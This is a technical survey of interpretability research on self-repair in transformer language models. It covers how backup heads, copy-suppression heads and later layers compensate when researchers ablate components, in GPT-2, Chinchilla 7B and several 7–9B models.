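# Redundancy and Self-Repair Around Circuits in Larger Language Models

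## Circuits, ablation and the claim about larger models

Self-repair is the partial recovery of a language model's output after researchers remove one of its internal parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which parts of a trained network carry out which computations, remove a part to test whether it matters. If the output gets worse, they infer that it does. Self-repair weakens this inference because other parts contribute differently once the first is missing. The output then worsens less than it otherwise would, so an important part can look minor.

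Model size makes this harder, because much of the detailed work concerns small models. One way to apply its findings to large models is to assume that they use the same mechanism with more redundant components around it. Testing that assumption first requires some definitions.

### The residual stream and the logit difference

The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this architecture in terms that later work on self-repair adopted. Each token position has a running sum, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector. Every layer computes something from this sum and adds the result back to it.

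The model has two kinds of layer, attention and MLP. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one and adds its output independently. An MLP layer works within a single position, passing the stream through a large set of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream to a standard size (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, to give each token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

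*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the standard example. It studies indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. In this task, the model is given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". The main measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the correct name was 49%, because much of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names.

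That gap between 35 to 1 and 49% is a reason to prefer the logit difference. Anything that makes the model more inclined to produce *some* name raises both logits and cancels out in the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a second reason. The stream is a sum, so a head that writes in favour of Mary adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference whatever the other heads are doing. Its effect on probability depends on the starting point, and a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. They also point out that the logit difference can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, so it is useful to check the two logits separately as well.

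### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out one behaviour. Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 heads for the Mary-and-John task. Its core follows a simple procedure: find the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Some heads mark the second "John" as a repeat, and others use that mark to steer attention away from John. Three "name mover" heads then attend from the end of the prompt to "Mary" and copy the name into the output.

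The 26 heads also include a few that make the right answer less likely, and some backup heads that take over part of the copying if the name movers are removed. The term "primary mechanism" covers only the components that produce the behaviour in the undamaged model, so it includes the name movers but not their backups.

Researchers test whether a name mover head matters by ablating it, which means running the model and replacing the head's output with something else. Three choices of replacement are common.

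- Zero ablation writes zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant, which zeros take away along with everything else.
- Mean ablation writes the head's average output over some set of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with the same sentence structure but three unrelated names. The head then still signals that a name belongs here, but no longer which one.
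- Resample ablation writes the output that the same head produced on a different prompt. Single donor prompts give erratic results, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used 15 of them for each ablation.

These are not three routes to the same result. If the donor prompt has Mary and John in swapped roles, a resampled name mover does more than fall silent: it pushes for John. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such interventions on one scale. Take a prompt and a partner prompt with the opposite answer. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the component's activations on the two, and $\Delta$ the partner's activation minus the original one. Writing in a value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

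$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes exactly the signal that distinguishes the two prompts, and −1 inverts it. Suppose a neuron has activation 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones. On a true statement, zero ablation is a dose of −2, which is twice as far past neutral as a plain swap. On a false statement, it is a dose of +2, which doubles the signal the researcher meant to remove. The dose from mean ablation also depends on the data.

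*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, makes the general point that the outcome of an ablation depends on the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution, and that papers often leave these choices implicit. This can mislead comparisons between a small model and a large one, because the same procedure may remove different amounts of signal from each.

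### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component can affect the answer directly or through later components. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) explains this with a diagram of three nodes, in which A affects B both directly and through C. For example, A could be a name mover, C a later head that reads A's output, and B the logit difference. The *total effect* of changing A is the change in B when C is allowed to respond. The *direct effect* is the change in B when C is held at its original value.

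Ablating a head measures its total effect on the logits. Its direct effect can be calculated without ablation, because the final residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs. Multiplying the head's output vector by the unembedding matrix and dividing by the normalisation scale from the undamaged run gives the head's direct contribution to each logit. Researchers call this direct logit attribution.

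McGrath and colleagues measured the direct contribution of whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts, along with the effect of ablating them. For most prompts and layers, the direct contribution was larger than the effect of ablation, so something downstream was making up the difference. Without this compensation, ablation should have at least as large an effect as the direct contribution, because it removes that contribution and also deprives later components of output they needed.

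Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned that difference into a definition for single heads:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the output when the head is ablated, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. Ablation reduces this to about zero, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for three fifths of the lost direct effect.

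The formula can also return a negative number. If the logit in that example had fallen by 0.8, the result would be −0.3. Rushing and Nanda would rather call this downstream breakage, since later components have simply done worse without their input. (A head that pushed against the right answer in the first place is different; negative self-repair is what one would expect there.)

Their "logit" is the logit of the correct next token minus the average logit over the vocabulary. This suits ordinary text, where no single wrong answer stands out, but their figures are not directly comparable with those from the Mary-and-John task, which use the difference between the two names' logits. For example, a response that raises both names' logits equally can count as repair under their measure but leaves the difference between the names unchanged.

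### Where the repair comes from

A single number for self-repair doesn't show which components did the repairing. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) divided that number exactly among components. On the Mary-and-John task, they targeted what they call retrieval heads, which use attention to pick out the names and include name-mover heads. They sorted all heads and MLP layers into three groups: the targeted heads, the copy-suppression heads (which lower the logit of a name that the model already predicts and that appears earlier in the text), and everything else.

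Write the logit difference as the sum of the three groups' direct contributions plus a remainder. Its change after an ablation is then the sum of four changes, and naming each of them gives

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

- $D$, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the targeted heads lose.
- $R$ is released suppression, the amount by which the copy-suppression heads now subtract less than before.
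- $B$ is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers.
- $N$ is the part due to the final normalisation. The other terms all use the scale from the undamaged run, while the damaged model rescales a stream of a different size.
- $H$, the output harm, is the fall in the logit difference that remains.

Total repair is $D - H$, or $R + B + N$. With a single targeted head, this is Rushing and Nanda's formula with the signs reversed and the logit difference in place of the logit. The identity holds by construction, so it can't be wrong about the model as a hypothesis can, but how informative it is depends on how well the groups were chosen.

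In GPT-2 XL, the largest model of the GPT-2 family, Gupta and colleagues zeroed the ten retrieval heads with the largest direct contributions. Before the ablation, the copy-suppression heads reduced the correct name's lead by 0.41 logits, about 9% of it. Afterwards they reduced it by 0.32 logits less, so $R = 0.32$. The remaining heads and MLP layers together added $B = 0.51$. Total repair was 0.97 logits, which is how much larger the correct name's lead was than it would have been if the ten heads had been zeroed and nothing else had changed. Subtracting $R$ and $B$ leaves about 0.14 for $N$. A bit more than half of the repair came from other components contributing more, a third from suppressors subtracting less, and the rest from rescaling.

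Self-repair can also follow damage other than ablation. In Pythia-410M, a small model from another family, the same team used a deliberately crude scheme to round the weights of ten retrieval heads to 4-bit integers. The heads kept running, but their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits. The output fell by 0.54 logits, so repair made up the other 1.16.

$B$ is the net sum of every increase and decrease outside the other two groups, including changes in retrieval heads that were not ablated. A $B$ near zero might therefore mean that nothing responded, or that thirty heads responded in directions that cancelled.

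### Three kinds of redundancy

People say "redundancy" of a model that keeps working after damage, and the word covers arrangements that have little in common.

One form of redundancy is parallel contribution. If three heads each add 1 logit in favour of Mary on every prompt, independently of the others, deleting one lowers the logit difference by exactly 1. There is no self-repair, but Mary still has the higher logit, so a researcher who counts right answers sees no damage. The three name movers in GPT-2 small contribute in roughly this way when the model is intact, though they also have backups.

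A backup head, by contrast, contributes little until the primary heads are missing and more afterwards, so inspecting the undamaged model tends to miss it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures this for the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model separates these eight from the others only a little better than chance (0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ranking heads by how much their importance grows once the three name movers are ablated gives 0.94.

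The output can also recover because heads that oppose the answer have less effect, without any component taking over the lost work. In the undamaged model, copy-suppression heads reduce Mary's lead because the name movers have promoted Mary. Without the name movers, the copy-suppression heads have less to act on and subtract less.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show how easily erasure and self-repair can be confused. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$. In the erasure version, $f = -x$, so the output is zero with or without damage. In the self-repair version, $f$ is zero while $x$ is intact and becomes $u$ when $x$ is not. Setting $x$ to zero changes the output in neither case, so an experimenter who sees only the ablation result can't tell a component that cancels the signal from one that replaces it. The two can be distinguished by the value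 of $f$ before the damage.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backup and weakening opposition are fundamentally different. They varied the signal in a few key neurons in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured what downstream components contributed to a true-or-false verdict. Most of the components that responded did so roughly linearly, with a slope already present in the intact model, rather than staying inactive until some threshold. A component that slightly opposes the answer in the intact model will look like a backup that switched on if its contribution crosses zero as the signal shrinks. If this pattern holds generally, an ablation can't establish that anything was held in reserve, because it samples only one point on the line. Whether a component's contribution was initially negative, near zero or positive still matters, because that determines how much opposition there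 is to release.

### The claim about larger models

The claim about size is that, as models grow, the primary mechanism stays the same and the compensation around it increases. On this view, a larger model completes the Mary-and-John prompt with the same kinds of heads doing the same steps, even if there are more of them and they sit in other layers.

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small, and McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model dozens of times larger. These results show that compensation occurs at both sizes, but they don't show how it changes with size, because the first concerns single heads on a name task and the second concerns whole layers on factual recall.

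Neither proposition implies the other. A large model could keep the circuit and lose the backups, or solve the task in a new way with a lot of compensation around it. The second proposition is also ambiguous, because "grows" could refer to the number of components that respond to damage or to the share of the deficit that they restore, $(D - H)/D$. These two measures moved in opposite directions between the smallest and largest Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested.

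The two propositions are, however, hard to separate in measurement. Suppose that removing the name movers lowers the output by 2 logits in a small model and by 0.4 in a large one. The large model may rely on other heads, in which case the first proposition is false. Or perhaps its name movers contribute just as much as the small model's and the rest of the network compensated for 1.6 logits, in which case both propositions are supported. The output harm is 0.4 either way, so one has to know $D$ to tell these cases apart.

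## Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed self-repair while checking a seemingly complete explanation of how GPT-2 small does the Mary-and-John task. According to that explanation, three name movers put "Mary" into the model's output. But when Wang and colleagues removed all three, the model surprisingly still ranked "Mary" above "John".

### From the repeated name to the answer

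Three positions in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" matter most: the first "John", the second "John" and the final "to", where the model predicts the next word. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching. They ran the model on the normal prompt but replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names, and let the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the logits or the input of one later head. All other heads kept their original outputs. If the logit difference dropped, that connection mattered. The outputs of the MLP layers along the way could still change, so this measure of a head's effect on the logits is slightly broader than the head's own contribution.

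The search produced seven groups of heads. In the usual notation, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy each word's identity one position forward |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first |
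| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it into the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Help to produce "Mary" once the name movers are gone |

The duplicate-token heads detect the repetition directly. The induction heads rely on a previous-token head, which has already written "John" into the position of the next word, "went". At the second "John", the induction heads attend to that position. Elsewhere, induction heads use this mechanism to continue a repeated sequence, but here their output mainly indicates the position of the first "John".

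At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) direct about half of their attention to the second "John" and read what the earlier heads wrote there. They pass two pieces of information into the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends: the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated the effects of the two by substituting S-inhibition outputs from altered prompts. With both intact, the logit difference was 3.55. With a random name in place of John's it was 2.45, and with the position inverted it fell to −0.99, which means "John" had the higher logit. Inverting both gave −3.16. Position therefore affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name does.

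The name movers do the last step by copying whatever name they attend to, and on average they place 59% of their attention on "Mary". In a test on the heads' weights, the input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Nothing else in this account writes the answer, so removing all three name movers should have ruined the model's performance.

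### Finding the backups

Each group had several members, and Wang and colleagues wanted to check that they had not missed any. They mean-ablated all three name movers at once, expecting the model to fail at the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model to see which heads now affected the logits. Heads that had contributed slightly before were now the main contributors, and the two negative name movers opposed the answer less (head 10.7 began to support it). The team classified eight of the heads that now helped as backup name movers, choosing those that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%. Some S-inhibition heads also contributed directly to the logits after the removal, but they were left out because they already belonged to a group. The team calls the choice arbitrary and reports that the exact selection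 makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

The eight backup heads did different things in the intact model. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) already looked like name movers. Two, 10.2 and 11.9, attended equally to both names and copied both, so their effects on the logit difference largely cancelled. Head 11.2 favoured "John", and 9.7 attended to the second "John". "Backup" therefore describes how these heads behave after the model is damaged.

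The "backup" label is doubtful for heads 9.0 and 9.7 even after the removal. Removing 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 cannot change what these two heads write, because 9.6 and 9.9 run in parallel with them and 10.0 runs later. Their measured effect can grow only because later MLP layers or the final normalisation process the same output differently. Wang and colleagues counted them as backups because they selected heads by their effect after the removal and did not require a head to write more than before.

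*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured the hand-over again on new prompts, where the intact model's logit difference was 2.57. Removing the three name movers raised the direct contribution of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, and the logit difference fell to 2.29, a loss of 11%. The backups' contribution grew step by step as more of the name movers were removed, while the contribution of randomly chosen heads stayed flat.

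A rise in the backups' contribution doesn't prove that they maintain the output, since something else might be doing that. The same team therefore removed the name movers while fixing the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond. This lowered the output by a further 0.57 logits, so the backups do contribute to the repair. But the drop was only about half of the 1.11-logit rise that had been blocked, which suggests that other components compensated for part of this second loss.

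### A circuit can be faithful and still incomplete

Wang and colleagues discovered the backups by removing the name movers, and they based a general test for circuits on that finding. The obvious check is faithfulness, which tests whether the circuit still performs like the whole model when everything outside it is mean-ablated. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit alone. $F(M)$ is 3.56, and the 26-head circuit falls 0.46 short of it, reaching 87% of the full model's logit difference.

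Faithfulness can't detect a missing backup. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and succeeds if either one works. A researcher who finds only the first will see it match the model perfectly. The completeness test therefore damages both sides in the same way. For a set of heads $K$ inside the circuit, the incompleteness score is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|,$$

the gap between the circuit without $K$ and the model without $K$. It should be small for every choice of $K$. In the two-circuit example, taking $K$ to be the whole first circuit leaves nothing on one side and a working model on the other.

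The team also tested a simpler circuit with no backups and no negative name movers. It passed the faithfulness check with a gap of just 0.1 from the full model, smaller than the 26-head circuit's gap. But it clearly failed the completeness check. When the team removed random sets of heads, or a whole group at a time, the full model kept far more of its performance than the simple circuit did. Comparing the two circuits on faithfulness alone would have given no reason to add the backups.

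The 26-head circuit passed these two versions of the test but failed a third, in which a search added heads to $K$ one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. Some of the resulting sets gave scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the simpler circuit did about as badly. These sets mixed heads from different groups (one had two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head), and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common. So GPT-2 small has redundancy beyond the eight documented backups. The search for backups also covered only attention heads, so it would have missed any compensation in the MLP layers.

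### Whole layers in a larger model

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind came to the subject while automating ablation studies, when they found that the network's computation changed as they removed parts of it. They studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model built on the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla and ablated one entire attention or MLP layer at a time.

Their prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements made to test methods for editing a model's knowledge. Each prompt joins a subject to a relation and stops before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They tracked the logit of the intact model's most likely token, minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

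"The Hydra Effect" compares two measurements for every layer and prompt: the layer's direct effect (the "unembedding measure") and the effect of replacing the layer's output with its outputs from 15 other prompts (resample ablation). The two should be closely related, but their correlation was low except in the late layers.

To find out why, the researchers measured each layer's contribution in the intact model, then ablated a single layer and measured every layer's contribution again. Information flows only forward, so the contributions of earlier layers can't change, and any change outside the ablated layer must come from later layers. Averaged over the 15 substitutes, the ablated layer's contribution was about zero, though it varied a lot between individual substitutes.

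In the lead example of *The Hydra Effect*, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more than it had in the intact run, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The effect is named after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. *The Hydra Effect* notes in a footnote that the myth fits loosely, because sometimes only one head grows in importance and the repair is partial.

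The example doesn't show what layer 20 replaces. It might only restore the lost push towards the answer, or it might also supply intermediate information that other layers used to get from layer 18. McGrath and colleagues point out that separating these possibilities would require experiments with several ablations at once. They call their early examples "largely anecdotal", so they repeated the procedure for every layer on all 1,209 prompts.

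### How much the later layers restore

For the full dataset they added up the responses of all later layers into one number, the compensatory effect:

$$\text{CE} = \sum_{\text{later attention}} \Delta\text{DE} + \sum_{\text{later MLPs}} \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is now the change in each later layer's own direct effect. They compared this with the direct effect of the layer they had removed.

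A layer's direct effect and the damage from ablating it were correlated only in the middle of the network. Early layers have almost no direct effect, but ablating them does a lot of damage because everything later depends on them. The last layers show the opposite pattern, since little comes after them to compensate. The correlation was strongest at layer 23, where it accounted for 92% of the variance.

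That 92% measures how predictable the response is, not how much of the loss is repaired. The amount repaired depends on the slope, which is the number of logits the later layers add for each logit removed. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so the model did not fully recover. McGrath and colleagues estimate the repair at roughly 70% in the middle layers, where compensation is strongest.

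Some of this compensation comes from what McGrath and colleagues call erasure, rather than from the Hydra effect. In the intact model, many late MLP layers reduced the logit of the leading token. When the researchers ablated an attention layer that promoted the token, these MLP layers reduced its logit by less.

The proportions changed with depth. After ablations in earlier layers, later attention accounted for much more of the response. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from weaker erasure. So attention layers replacing one another explains very little of the most orderly compensation in the study, the 92% case, although the paper's summary attributes it to the Hydra effect.

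Rushing and Nanda later confirmed that the phenomenon is general by ablating single heads on ordinary text in several model families. Later work has also revised what "taking over" means. McGrath and colleagues had already noticed that the responses were approximately linear, and Ahmad and colleagues found a linear pattern in 68 of the 81 downstream directions they examined. If layer 20 responds this way, it can take over without detecting that anything is missing. However, Ahmad and colleagues did not test GPT-2 small, so its backups may behave differently.

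The balance between replacement and weaker opposition also depends on how researchers group the components. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues found that after they removed twenty or more retrieval heads, the remaining components supplied at least twice as much repair as released copy suppression did. This looks like a Hydra effect, but the remaining components include the MLP layers, so their total would also include any repair from weaker MLP erasure.

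### Was it dropout?

Both teams wondered why a model would have this ability. Components don't go missing in normal use, so backups seem to waste parameters.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each step. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which makes a network perform badly if it relies on any single value and so favours solutions with some spare capacity. This was a reasonable guess, but ordinary dropout removes scattered values, which is much milder than deleting three whole heads.

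McGrath and colleagues then found compensation in Chinchilla 7B, which DeepMind had trained without any dropout, including the variants that skip entire layers. They wrote that this disproved the dropout hypothesis. It does disprove the strong version, in which self-repair requires dropout, but it leaves open whether dropout produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small or makes compensation stronger. The two models also differ in size and training data, and the two studies removed different components on different tasks.

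GPT-Neo looks like a better comparison, since its smallest version is about the size of GPT-2 small and its developers reportedly used no dropout. In the discussion of *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a video made with Arthur Conmy and two of his co-authors on the paper, Neel Nanda passed on Conmy's remark that GPT-Neo seems to have some backup heads. Nanda called this "wild" because he too would have expected dropout to cause them.

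One contributor to that thread concluded from an experiment that compensation still occurs without dropout, but to a lesser extent. The prompt was ten random tokens followed by the same ten again. Four heads in layer 6 had the attention pattern of induction heads. Ablating head 6.1 made the model's predictions worse, while ablating the other three made them better. When 6.1 was already ablated, however, ablating the other three made the predictions worse, so they had become useful.

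This is weaker evidence for backup heads than it appears. All four heads are in the same layer, so removing 6.1 can't have changed the other three heads' outputs. Either later layers used those outputs differently, as the contributor guessed, or the heads' effects on the measure of prediction error aren't additive. The comparison with GPT-2 is also imperfect. Other participants called GPT-Neo very unusual for its size, and one said it solves the Mary-and-John task through combinations of MLP layers.

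*Copy Suppression* (2023) offers another hint that dropout may affect the amount of self-repair. It found weaker instances of copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. But those models also use separate matrices for reading tokens in and writing them out, while GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, and this could explain the difference. Isolating dropout would require training two models that differ in nothing else and ablating the same kind of heads in each, which none of these studies did.

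### Explanations that don't need dropout

As an alternative, McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training might occasionally break a component by accident as it adjusts the weights. A network that tolerates such breakage would learn better, even if the tolerance is useless after training. They called this "natural dropout" and reported no test of it.

Arora, replying in the GPT-Neo discussion, suggested a simpler explanation, that the backup heads may have other main functions and merely happen to be useful for this task when the usual heads are gone. If so, the backup heads are not wasteful, because the model uses them for other tasks. Wang and colleagues had made a related point in a footnote, saying that perfectly redundant parts are unlikely to survive training, but that parts can easily look redundant to someone who studies only a narrow part of the model's behavior.

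Rushing and Nanda found that, on more general text, the backup name movers sometimes move names in the undamaged model. They are therefore working heads that are inactive on Mary-and-John prompts. Rushing and Nanda also fed the backups, which sit mostly in later layers, the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups began moving names. Both kinds of head seem to respond to the same cue in the stream, which the name movers in the intact model usually read first and then remove.

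This led to a broader hypothesis, iterative inference, in which each layer treats the current residual stream as a draft of the answer and reduces whatever error is left. If an early head corrects the error, later heads have little to correct. If someone removes the early head, the error stays in the stream until a later head with the same ability corrects it. Self-repair would then be a by-product of how these models normally build up an answer, with or without dropout.

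Rushing and Nanda present the iterative inference hypothesis as speculative and list evidence against it. In their experience, previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. The S-inhibition heads don't fit well either. They belong to a sequence in which each step needs the previous step's output, and a later layer can't easily redo such a step by itself. If the hypothesis is right, it explains backups for the last step of the Mary-and-John circuit much better than for the earlier steps.

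## Suppressing components that relax when their input is removed

When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small, the two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, lowered Mary's logit by less than before. Suppose a head subtracts 1 logit from Mary's lead in the intact model but only 0.4 after the removal. The lead is then 0.6 logits larger than it would be if the head still subtracted 1, even though no other component has started copying "Mary" in place of the name movers.

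Head 10.7 pushes against the right answer in the Mary-and-John task. *Copy Suppression* studied the head on ordinary web text and found that this task gives a misleading picture of it. The head mainly lowers the logits of words that the model is about to repeat, and repeating them is often a mistake.

### What head 10.7 does

Take the prompt "All's fair in love and". Three things happen:

1. Components in earlier layers raise the logit of "love", a word that is already in the text.
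2. Head 10.7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love", which leaves "war" better placed.

The second step depends on attention, in which a head compares a query, computed from the current position, with a key from each earlier position and attends where the two match. By layer 10, the residual stream at the current position already favours the word that the model is about to predict, and 10.7's query reflects this. The team checked this on the weights alone, using the unembedding vector of one token as the query and the model's early representations of all tokens as the keys. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best match was the same token. The match was weaker when the query was also an early representation. This suggests that the head responds to predicted tokens in particular and isn't just matching similar vectors, which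 could happen because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and write them out.

For the third step, the team calculated what the head writes when it attends to a given token. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the team removed everything else the head does. They kept only its attention to the tokens the model already predicted most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' logits. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original's direct effect on the model's predictions.

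Suppression of this kind is useful on ordinary text. The team found that head 10.7 reduced the model's overconfidence more than any other head, but left open whether this is why such heads form in training. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (2025), a reproducibility study, examined prompts that contradict a fact the model has learnt. Its results suggest that the heads favouring the true answer do so through general copy suppression, by lowering the logit of whatever could be copied from the prompt. In the Mary-and-John task, the same behaviour hurts performance because the right answer is a word that must be copied from the prompt.

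### Why removing the name movers weakens it

On the Mary-and-John prompt, the prediction that triggers the suppression comes from the name movers. To test this, the team changed only the input that the negative heads received from the name movers, replacing it with the name movers' outputs on prompts with unrelated names. Before the change, the negative heads attended much more to "Mary" than to "John". Afterwards, the difference in attention was 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. The name movers therefore control which name these heads suppress, and removing them leaves the negative heads with little input that singles out "Mary".

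To estimate how much this contributes to self-repair, the team compared each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating the name movers. If $x_c$ is head $c$'s contribution before and $y_c$ its contribution after, its share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

where the sum runs over all the later heads. The two negative heads accounted for 39%. The figure is a share of what attention heads restored, so it leaves out MLP layers and the final normalisation. Gupta and colleagues' figure of about a third for GPT-2 XL includes both.

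Suppressors also compensate for one another. Once 10.7 has lowered a word's logit, 11.10 has less to suppress, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more. The route through 11.10 explained up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on prediction error. In the Mary-and-John task, this self-repair lowers the right answer's logit, so ablating one suppressor understates how much it had been lowering that logit.

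This explanation of what triggers head 10.7 is incomplete. If the head responded only to the prediction of "Mary", the part of the name movers' output that points along Mary's unembedding vector should explain its attention. When the team split the output into that part and the remainder, the remainder affected the head's attention slightly more, and they do not know what it represents.

*Copy Suppression* also compared the negative heads with the backups. When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more and the backups attend to it less. Negative heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, while backups raise it. Removing the name movers reverses both changes in attention, and both reversals raise the logit of "Mary". The paper found this pattern in the weights connecting the heads, using 141 names, so the name movers' influence on the backups is already present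 in the intact model. The direction of Mary's unembedding vector explains almost none of that influence.

### A straight line instead of a switch

A single ablation can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to its input, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually, on their scale from +1 (unchanged) through 0 (removed) to −1 (inverted). They propose that a downstream component $r$ follows

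$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

$E_r$ is the component's contribution to the correct answer, and is negative if the component opposes that answer. $\lambda$ is the dose. The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution that remains at dose 0, when the targeted signal no longer distinguishes right from wrong answers. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the contribution depends on that signal.

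If $\gamma_r$ is positive, the component is a relay. It passes the signal on, so its contribution to the correct answer falls as the signal weakens. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight, and its contribution rises instead. The slope $\gamma_r$ is the same before and after the intervention.

They tested the law on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether it was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the stated fact. They kept the pairs where the model judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. The score was the average logit of the correct verdict's tokens minus the average logit of the opposite verdict's tokens.

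In each model, the team disturbed a "core" of one or two neurons. Setting these neurons to their values on the partner statement lowered the score by 53 to 57%, which the team describes as the core's share of the total effect. But this is a dose of −1, which reverses the core's contribution to the score. If the response is linear, removing that contribution would lower the score by only about half as much.

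The team used two interventions to measure a downstream component. They first set the core to a chosen dose. Then, in that altered model, they gave the downstream component the activation it would have on the partner statement, with the partner's core altered by the matching dose. $E_r$ is the resulting fall in the score. It includes any influence through later components, unlike the direct contributions behind the 39% figure.

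The components here were smaller than heads. Each was a single direction, such as one neuron or one output channel of an attention head, that writes a fixed vector into the stream. Of the 81 directions that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. These were 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

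To test the shape of the response, the team fitted lines to the contributions at doses +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½. The predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model, and a median error of 9% of a direction's range of response. This is good evidence for a smooth, nearly straight response, but it cannot rule out every gentle curve because the test doses lie between those used for fitting. The fit also needed separate constants for true and false statements; with a single constant, the prediction failed in Mistral.

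One neuron in Gemma's layer 38 is an example of a suppressing component that relaxes. Averaged over true and false statements, it contributed −1.07 in the intact model and +0.54 at dose −1. A straight line through those points has a constant of −0.26 and a slope of −0.81. With the core's signal exactly removed, the neuron would therefore still oppose the correct verdict, at about a quarter of its original strength. It would start to help only after the core had begun to push toward the wrong verdict.

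Many of the larger reversals needed even stronger interventions. In Mistral, eight directions went from opposing the verdict or having no effect on it to supporting it. None did so reliably on both kinds of statement at dose −1; they needed a dose of −3 or beyond. Over the range from intact to removed, these directions mostly opposed the verdict less strongly.

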